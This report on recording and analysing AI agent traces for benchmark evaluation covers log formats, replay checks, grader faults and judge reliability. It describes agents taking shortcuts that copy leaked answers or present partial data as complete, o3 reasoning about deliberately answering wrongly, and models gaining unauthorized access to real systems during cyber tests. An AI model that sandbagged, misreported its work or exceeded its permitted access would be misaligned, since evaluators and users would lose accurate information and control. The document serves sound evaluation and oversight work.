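Kirgis and colleagues point out that a model's reasoning can reveal its intentions before any tool call does. Some providers return only a summary of that reasoning or nothing at all. Just before GPT-5.6 Sol launched its expensive script, OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning included the phrase "keeping an eye on the budget". The summary doesn't show whether the model underestimated the cost of the script or never calculated it.

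Missing reasoning can also make an agent look less careful than it was. Adeniji and colleagues counted how often agents replaced a wrong calculator result with a better value without mentioning the error or repeating the calculation. They treat the counts as upper limits for models whose providers don't return the reasoning, because those models may have noted the error there.

A blank reasoning field is ambiguous, because the model may not have reasoned, the provider may have withheld the text, or the harness may have failed to save it. The log should record which of these happened. When it doesn't, token counts can help, because all major providers count reasoning as output, according to UK AISI. If a response has 40 words of visible text but used 6,000 output tokens, the model almost certainly did a lot of reasoning that the trace doesn't show.

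### How the run ended and how the grader judged it

When a limit stops a run, Inspect records the type and value of the limit. It has a separate label for runs that a person stopped. If a trace doesn't record why a run ended, a cut-off run looks like an ordinary failure. If the arithmetic audit had lacked this information, nobody could have separated nemotron-3-ultra's runs at the step limit from those that stopped without an answer, and the bounds calculated earlier would have been less informative.

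A saved copy of the final state lets the evaluator regrade the run after fixing a faulty grader. Without it, the evaluator has to keep the old verdict or repeat the run, and the agent may behave differently the second time.

The trace should also include the grader's input, instructions and decision. In the chemistry task, agents had to write their final answer on a line with a set label. Llama 3.1 left out this line in 25 of 840 runs, and the grader treated all 25 as unanswered, although 17 contained the correct value. The submissions show that the model had failed to follow the format in those 17 runs, whereas the scores alone would suggest that it had failed to find the values. Whether a formatting error should count as a failure depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

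Evaluators sometimes correct a grade after reading a trace. Adeniji and colleagues stored each correction beside the automatic label, so later readers could see both. Inspect also keeps a history of changes to its logs.

### Serving faults that look like model failures

The software on the server that runs the model turns the model's text into tool calls that the harness can execute. If this conversion fails, the harness may receive the call as ordinary text. The run may then end because there is no call to execute.

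This affected gpt-oss-20b in the chemistry task. When the model requested several lookups in one turn, the server sometimes failed to recognize them and returned them as text, which ended 359 runs. To measure ordinary performance, Adeniji and colleagues also ran all 280 questions with tools that always returned correct results. The model scored 52% across all of those runs, but 97% in the ones the server handled correctly.

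The 97% may be slightly too high, because questions that need several lookups were probably harder and more likely to trigger the fault. But four other models, which didn't have this problem, scored between 93% and 100% with correct tools, so the model's true score on the chemistry questions is probably much closer to 97% than to 52%.

On the arithmetic questions, 340 of Mistral Large 3's 1,000 runs ended in a server error. The harness required a tool call in the first turn, but in 322 of the 340 runs the model replied in prose instead. The server reported 302 of the errors as failures to read a tool call. In 319 cases, the error came before any tool had returned a result, so the study's deliberately wrong calculator results couldn't have caused those errors.

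| Model and task | Runs the server completed | Score if errors count as failures | Score in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, chemistry with correct tools | 53% | 52% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3, arithmetic | 66% | 57% | 87% |

Adeniji and colleagues attribute Mistral's errors to how the harness and the server worked together. That seems less clear-cut than in the chemistry case, because the model did write prose where the harness required a call. A different harness could have accepted the reply or prompted the model again. The model may also have answered directly more often on easy problems. If so, the 87% leaves out many easy problems and is too low. Reading the 322 replies would show how many contained the right answer.

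Evaluators should therefore publish, alongside the score, the share of runs that the server completed. They also need to separate server faults from calls that the model wrote badly. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* shows a model failing a task in one of four attempts because it had trouble forming a correct function call. That failure would normally count against the model. If the parsed call alone doesn't show what caused a failure, the provider's raw response may.

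According to Kapoor and colleagues, scaffolds can also fail without any visible error, which makes the model look weaker than it is. For example, if a scaffold drops a tool's result before the next turn, the agent may keep repeating the same search. The log would show whether the result reached the model, but only if the log contains each of the model's inputs in full.

### Testing a log by replay

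To replay a trace, an evaluator sends the recorded arguments to the same tool again and compares the new results with the recorded ones. A mismatch means the log is wrong, the tool has changed, or the tool doesn't always return the same result.

Adeniji and colleagues replayed every recorded tool call in 10,881 traces, and all the results matched. Their tools made random errors, but a known seed for each run made those errors reproducible. If the trace records that the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, a replay with the same seed should return 5 again. A result of 6 would mean that the log or the software that inserted the errors was faulty.

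The tool also has to use the same data as in the original run. Each chemistry trace contains a fingerprint of the database, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if any record changes. The replay software rejects traces whose fingerprint doesn't match the current database. Without this check, an update to the database could make an accurate log look false.

Replaying calls one by one tests the recorded results, but it may not reveal that a call is missing. When tools change the environment, the evaluator can also compare final states. In the rebooking example, the evaluator would replay all seven calls in order on a fresh copy of the airline's database, then compare the result with the saved database. If the log had lost the call that added the bag, the replayed reservation would have no bag, unlike the saved one. The comparison would not reveal a missing search, because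 searching doesn't change the database.

Replay also can't confirm what the model read or wrote. A log could record every tool result correctly and still omit a summary that misled the agent. Running the model again to see whether it gives the same responses is a weaker test, since models can answer differently under identical conditions.

### Log formats

Inspect writes a log for every evaluation that includes the task, the model, the settings and a list of events for each run. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that Inspect saves repeated messages only once, because each turn's input repeats most of the previous turn's. Together with better compression, this cut logs of typical agent benchmarks to about a tenth of their previous size.

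By default, Inspect keeps the provider's raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that ended in an error. Evaluators can choose to keep all of them, which would help them investigate faults that appear late in a run without causing an error.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and many companies use it to monitor their products. It records each operation as a *span*, with a start time, an end time and a list of attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines attributes for model responses and tool calls, but leaves most of their content out by default.

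| Content | Inspect | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name and call identifier | Recorded | Recommended |
| Tool arguments and results | Recorded | Only if the developer opts in |
| Instructions and messages | Recorded | Only if the developer opts in |
| Tool definitions | Recorded | Not recommended by default |

With OpenTelemetry's defaults, a log of the Sunday search would show that the agent used the flight search at 10:02 and that the search took 0.7 seconds, but not the date the agent searched for or the fare it found. These defaults are sensible for a product in daily use, where messages can contain customers' private data and take up a lot of storage. They are unsuitable for evaluation, so evaluators should opt in to recording the content. OpenTelemetry also has attributes for a score and a pass or fail label, so the grade can be part of the same record.

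OpenTelemetry still lists these conventions as in development. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the attribute that identifies the provider. A log should therefore include the version of the conventions it follows, because software written for a different version may treat a renamed field as missing.

Kirgis and colleagues think the variety of log formats is useful for now because it keeps the field from settling too early on a poor one, but they want tools to be able to read each other's logs. Some already can. Transluce's *Inspect* explains how to import Inspect logs into Docent, a program for searching and analysing traces.

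Logging software also has faults. Kapoor and colleagues found serious bugs in Weave, the logging tool they used for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and helped fix them. UK AISI fixed a problem that made Inspect read damaged, incomplete logs as empty, which could have led readers to conclude that the agent had done nothing.

### Publishing traces and the objections to it

Several benchmarks publish traces along with scores, including SWE-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of every run on their leaderboard, a total of 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run. By contrast, developers who test their own models before release usually ask the public to trust the results without seeing the logs. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release those logs by default, with restrictions on access where necessary.

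They expect benchmark designers and developers to object on grounds of contamination, privacy and trade secrets. Contamination means a model was exposed to a benchmark's tasks or answers before being tested on them. A successful trace often contains a complete solution, which could end up in a later model's training data or in an agent's search results. Traces may also include customers' names or passwords, and prompts and tools that a company wants to keep from competitors.

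Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details from traces and giving independent evaluators access to material that can't be public. Removing details works well for many privacy problems. For example, an evaluator can replace each customer's name with its own code throughout, and readers can still follow what the agent did. Removing details works less well for trade secrets, because removing a company's prompt also removes the instructions that readers need to judge whether the agent cheated. It can't do much about contamination without removing the solution, which is often the part worth checking. The trace should mark each removal so that readers don't mistake the gap for something the agent failed to do.

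Restricted access can protect complete traces, but then most readers have to trust the few people who can see them. When deciding who gets access, a developer could favour evaluators who are unlikely to criticize it.

An evaluator could combine the two approaches by publishing the order and times of the calls, each run's grade and the reason it ended, while storing the full content elsewhere. OpenTelemetry supports this by letting a span refer to content stored separately under its own access rules. Anyone could use the public part to count cut-off runs and server errors, but they would still need access to the full content to check whether an agent had looked up the answer.

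## What traces reveal about a benchmark score

Large evaluations produce far more text than anyone can read. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, so Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 2,184 of its 21,730 traces for particular behaviours. Such systematic searches, called log analysis, have shown that some benchmark scores were too high and others too low. But the labels they produce, such as "cheated" or "checked its work", can also be wrong.

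### From a question to a label

Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding what the analysis is for before writing the labelling instructions, which they call a rubric, because the purpose determines which labelling errors are acceptable. To find out whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, an evaluator needs to catch nearly every case but can tolerate false alarms, since there will be few enough to check by hand. Finding out whether agents that test their code succeed more often requires labels with few false positives and few false negatives.

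One way to write a rubric is to start with a broad question, read some traces and narrow the question until it has clear conditions. On AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the vague question "Did the agent struggle with its tools?" with whether the agent failed at the same navigation action at least twice in a row without changing its approach. An agent that makes the same useless click three times to close a pop-up gets the label, but one that tries a different button after the first failure doesn't.

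A language model, the judge, then applies the rubric to every trace, and people check a sample of its labels. *Precision* is the share of flagged traces that show the behaviour, and *recall* is the share of traces showing the behaviour that were flagged. Kapoor and colleagues read between 31 and 49 flagged traces for each of three rubrics and found precision of 87% to 100%. They did not measure recall, because missed cases are much harder to find than false alarms when traces are long.

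An evaluator who doesn't know a judge's recall can't say how common a behaviour is. Suppose the judge flags 40 of 1,000 traces and is right about 36. If the behaviour also occurs in 2% of the other 960 traces, the judge has missed about 19 cases, so its recall is only about 65%. The evaluator would have to read a sample of the unflagged traces to estimate that 2%.

The last step is to compare how often the label appears in failed and successful runs. For example, if agents cheat almost only in runs that fail, cheating can't have raised the score much. The table shows four of the comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues. In CORE-Bench, agents must reproduce the results of published research by running its code, and in SciCode they must program scientific algorithms. A SciCode run counts as successful if it solved any part of the task, because so few agents finished a whole one.

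| Benchmark | Label | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Obstacle in the environment | 56% | 2% |
| CORE-Bench | Obstacle in the environment | 40% | 11% |
| CORE-Bench | Broke an instruction | 63% | 28% |
| SciCode | Tool error | 98% | 100% |

Nearly every run on SciCode had a tool error, so the label doesn't explain why some runs failed. The large difference on AssistantBench is less informative than it looks, because the rubric there counts an obstacle, such as a browser crash, only if the run ended without a final answer. Successful runs could therefore almost never get the label.

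Long runs also distort these comparisons because they have more chances to receive a label. In the audit by Adeniji and colleagues, a calculator sometimes returned wrong results. Nemotron-3-ultra's accuracy was about 26 points lower in runs with at least one wrong result than in runs with none. But runs already stuck in loops made more calls and so received more wrong results. When the researchers compared runs only by whether the first result was wrong, which chance alone decided, the gap was 8.4 points.

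Even a fair comparison may not show that fixing an error would have made the run succeed, since the agent might have failed at the next step. To find out, an evaluator would have to save the run's state at the error, correct the error and let the agent continue. Kapoor and colleagues could not afford to do this.

### Scores that were too high

On AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent searching the web came across the benchmark's answers, either in a public copy of the dataset or in a research paper. In at least two of them, the agent carried on without using the answer, so the effect on scores was probably small. Evaluators should therefore label finding an answer separately from using it.

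Other agents took shortcuts that the tasks did not allow. On CORE-Bench, some read a result from the files instead of running the code, or guessed a plausible value when the code failed. On AssistantBench, an agent that needed ten years of snowfall data found data for only some of the years and presented the result as complete. Guesses like these sometimes earn credit, but a user who relied on them would be worse off than if the agent had admitted failure.

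The most damaging problem was in the evaluation software. τ-bench's official code includes a scaffold that shows the model worked examples before each task, and those examples included tasks from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this through log analysis after spending about $1,000 on runs with the scaffold, and they discarded every result from it.

A correct result can also overstate how useful an agent's work is. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study that found software project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests, often because of poor code quality.

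### Scores that were too low

According to Kirgis and colleagues, tool errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. But an error in a failed run may not have caused the failure, as the SciCode figures show. Changing the tools and running the agent again gives stronger evidence. Researchers at Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by 10% just by installing software packages that the scaffold lacked.

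Conflicting instructions can cause a sensible response to be graded as wrong. AssistantBench instructs agents to return an empty answer if they can't find the information, but one scaffold instead instructed them to write an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents followed the scaffold and explained what they could not find, and the grader treated the explanation as an answer. AssistantBench also instructs agents not to guess, which led Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold some answers even after it had found the right information.

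Graders can be wrong too. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug on HCAST, a set of software tasks from METR, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 16%. On CORE-Bench, overly strict tolerances for numerical answers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%.

A model may also decline to show what it can do. AISI published an early case study of transcript analysis in October 2025, in its *Science of Evaluations* series. In one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, according to Kirgis and colleagues, some models refused the task and others stopped working on it. The benchmark scored both as failures, so researchers who looked only at the scores could have concluded that the models lacked the skill. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found cases in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer science questions wrongly, and a score doesn't distinguish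 such answers from honest mistakes.

### Faults in half of τ-bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues applied the method to τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, using runs by 13 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They began with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and tasks on which stronger models did relatively badly. The second criterion is especially useful because stronger models should do better on a task that is merely hard, but may do worse on one whose answer key requires breaking the airline's policy.

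Two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read failed runs and decided whether the agent or the task was at fault. The researchers then checked every task by hand and found faults in 25:

- On nine tasks, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade.
- On eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, for example about which reservation to cancel.
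- On eight, the database, a tool or the grader was faulty. One tool for upgrading a seat changed the price but not the cabin.

Pass^5 is the chance that five runs of a task all succeed. Across the 13 models, it averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 tasks without faults. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half.

The increase by itself is weak evidence for that conclusion. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks is equivalent to solving 10.4 tasks, and an average of 40.0% over 25 tasks is equivalent to solving 10.0. The 25 removed tasks therefore account for only 0.4 of a task, an average score of about 1.6%. Removing any 25 tasks with scores that low would roughly double the average, even if the tasks were sound. Because the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, a large increase was likely whatever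 the cause of the failures.

Two things suggest that the faults are real: the specific errors, which anyone can check against the policy and the database, and a separate review by Amazon AGI. Amazon's team flagged 24 tasks, and 20 of them were among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged. If each team had picked its tasks at random, about 12 would have matched. Some of the extra overlap could come from both teams looking closely at tasks that agents failed, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. Kirgis and colleagues learned of Amazon's findings only after finishing their own review.

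Even if all 25 faults are real, it isn't clear how well agents would do on repaired versions of those tasks.

| Assumption about the 25 tasks after repair | Average pass^5 on all 50 tasks |
|---|---|
| No agent solves any of them reliably | 20% |
| Agents do as well as on the other 25 | 40% |
| Every agent always solves all of them | 70% |

The claim that capability doubled corresponds to the middle row. To test it, an evaluator would have to repair the tasks and run the agents again. The corrected score may also be too high, because the judges considered only failed runs and so could not find tasks that agents passed unfairly. For example, an agent would pass a task involving a forbidden refund by doing nothing.

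The hand check caught many false flags. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, of which the researchers confirmed 23. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which they confirmed 24. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have thrown out 12 sound tasks.

### When a loop counts as a check

In their October 2026 audit, Adeniji and colleagues could test labels more directly because they knew which of the calculator's results were wrong. Suppose the calculator returns 29 when the correct value is 30, and the agent continues with 30 without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. One automatic detector correctly records that the agent did not use the wrong value in later steps. Another looks for repeated calculations, finds none, and records that the agent did not check the result. Someone who saw only the second label might wrongly think the agent had accepted the calculator's result.

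All eight models silently replaced some wrong results. Of their wrong results whose later effect was clear from the trace, nemotron-3-ultra silently replaced 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 replaced 57% and Mistral Large 3 replaced 85%. The figure for nemotron-3-ultra is probably low because it often got stuck repeating the same calculation, not because it disclosed errors more often. The detector doesn't count a replacement as silent if the agent repeats the calculation.

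These shares are approximate. Two people labelled a sample without seeing the automatic labels. One agreed with 75% of the silent replacements the detector had flagged, and the other with 87%. By their judgments, the detector caught only an estimated 50% to 71% of all such cases.

The detector for checking was less reliable. It labelled a trace "verified" if the agent repeated a calculation from an earlier step. One of the researchers compared this label with their own judgment on 81 traces:

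| | Reviewer: checked | Reviewer: did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: verified | 4 | 12 |
| Detector: not verified | 2 | 63 |

The two agreed on 67 of the 81 traces, or 83%. That sounds good, but a detector that never used the "verified" label would have agreed with the reviewer on 75 traces, or 93%, while detecting nothing. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce:

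κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two had given their labels independently, each using "checked" as often as they actually did. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The detector labelled 16 of the 81 traces "verified" and the reviewer labelled 6 as checked, so

p_e = (16/81 × 6/81) + (65/81 × 75/81) ≈ 0.76  
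κ = (0.83 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.29

The two reviews of τ-bench Airline agreed on 82% of the tasks. Each team flagged about half of the tasks, so chance alone would have produced 50% agreement. Their κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.64.

In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the detector had labelled a trace "verified" when the reviewer saw no check. The detector counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent repeated it because it was stuck in a loop. Ten of the 14 disagreements involved nemotron-3-ultra. On the 30 problems these traces came from, that model had the most runs labelled "verified" (11 of 30), so a ranking by this label would have rated it the most careful, but it also got stuck most often and had the most unfinished runs (10 of 30).

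The true agreement may be even lower, because the reviewer chose the traces and could see the automatic labels. Adeniji and colleagues therefore gave 40 randomly chosen traces to the two people who worked without those labels. One agreed with the detector at a κ of 0.28 and the other at −0.18, which is worse than chance. The two people agreed with each other at a κ of only 0.29. A more sophisticated detector wouldn't fix this, because people don't agree on what it should detect. The rubric first has to state whether an agent must repeat the calculation, work out the value another way or point out the error.

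How often agents check also depends on the task. On arithmetic, three of the models repeated 41% to 70% of the calculations that had returned a wrong result, but on chemistry questions with the same calculator, no model repeated any. The chemistry numbers were harder to work out mentally, so the models may not have noticed the errors. A verification rate measured on easy problems may therefore be a poor predictor of how an agent behaves on hard ones.

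### Grading each call for usefulness

The number of tool calls is an even cruder measure of an agent's work. An agent that made three calls may have been efficient or may have given up, and one that made twenty may have been thorough or stuck. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) used a judge to grade the calls themselves. It tested nine models in 2,620 conversations, each with three requests from a simulated user.

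The judge first labels each call as appropriate, questionable or unnecessary for the request. It then separately labels the call as efficient, redundant, a justified attempt or a justified retry. Repeating a search after a temporary error is a justified retry, but repeating one that already returned a full answer is redundant. The judge takes into account the information the agent had when it made the call, so a sensible search that finds nothing doesn't count against the agent.

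The judge then turns the second assessment into an efficiency score between 0 and 1. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Tool calls per conversation | Efficiency | Requests resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.6 | 0.70 | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.2 | 0.60 | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.6 | 0.43 | 57.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.4 | 0.44 | 67.9% |

GPT-4o-mini and GLM-5.2 made similar numbers of calls, but GLM-5.2 resolved many more requests. Across all nine models, the number of calls was almost unrelated to the number of requests resolved (rank correlation about −0.03).

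GPT-5.4-mini had the best efficiency score and the second-lowest success rate. It made no tool calls on 28% of opening requests, and resolved only 44% of those. The efficiency rubric gives full marks to an agent that never uses a tool, even when it should have used one. Efficiency is therefore most useful for comparing runs that succeeded.

The judge of success agreed with people fairly well (κ = 0.68), but it made mistakes. In one conversation, a tool converted a meeting time to Pacific time without allowing for daylight saving. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct time, and the judge failed the request because the answer didn't match the tool's result. In another, Gemma 4 repeated account balances that it had looked up for an earlier request. The judge called them invented because it could see only the part of the trace for the current request.

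### Objections to log analysis

Some evaluators think only the outcome should count. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* points out that a conversation can look like a success even when the booking record is unchanged. It also warns against requiring a fixed sequence of calls, because an agent can skip a redundant lookup or check the records in a different order and still complete the task.

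These are good arguments for grading runs by their outcomes, but traces are still needed to find out why runs fail, and Microsoft itself uses them for this. In its tests of 12 models on 507 business tasks, 77.5% of failed runs on average involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent did not recover from. Only 2.5% failed because the agent never tried to make the required change. A developer would fix these two problems in different ways.

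Kirgis and colleagues add that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will perform elsewhere. An agent that copies an answer from a published dataset gets the right result, but a customer's question has no published answer to copy.

Failures with the same score can also do very different amounts of harm. On τ-bench, Kapoor and colleagues saw an agent charge $2,010 to a customer with a budget of $1,000. That failure scores zero, as doing nothing would. The run used the scaffold with the leaked examples, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't show how often it occurs. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to break the airline's policy under pressure from a customer, although the two models' pass^5 scores were similar. That comparison covers only 13 tasks. A more detailed outcome check could detect some of these differences without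 using traces, for example by recording how much money went to the wrong place.

Better benchmarks would reduce the need for log analysis but not remove it. Comparing the τ-bench scaffold's examples with the test tasks beforehand would have exposed the leak with little effort, and someone who tried to follow each airline answer key under the airline's policy would have noticed many of the faults. Other problems appear only when an agent runs, such as benchmark and scaffold instructions that make sense separately but conflict when combined. Kirgis and colleagues also argue that designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as agents become more capable. Even after a benchmark is repaired, a new model or scaffold therefore brings back some of the need to read traces.

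The hardest objection to answer is that the judges of traces must themselves be evaluated. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a trace is much easier than completing the task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a good judge. That seems true of some labels. In the calculator audit, the automatic check of the final answer matched both people's judgments on all 40 randomly chosen traces, but the "verified" label on the same traces was close to useless. Evaluators therefore have to test each label separately against people's judgments. AISI published a statistical framework for assessing such judges in July 2025.

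Cost is a smaller problem. Kapoor and colleagues list a price of $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5. At that price, reading all 2.5 billion tokens of their logs once would cost about $3,100, or 8% of what the runs cost. Each new rubric needs another pass, but an evaluator can develop it on a small sample first. Spending the same money on about 8% more runs would make the scores slightly more precise but wouldn't reveal a leaked answer or a faulty grader.

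### Traces that nobody has read

A trace reveals a problem only once someone reads it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that some of the company's models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's review covered more than 141,000 items, far too many for people to read closely.

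An incident like this can be easy to miss in a benchmark score. If a test counts how many systems a model breaks into, the total doesn't show whether those systems belonged to the test or to someone else. The addresses in a complete trace would show this, but someone would have to check them.

Evaluators could catch many such actions early with simple rules that need no judge. For example, a program could list every outside website an agent sent data to and alert someone the same day. Judges could then look for less obvious behaviour, and people could read the flagged traces and a random sample of the rest. Evaluators who publish traces should state what share they have examined, by what method and how soon after the runs. Otherwise, readers may assume someone has checked all the traces.
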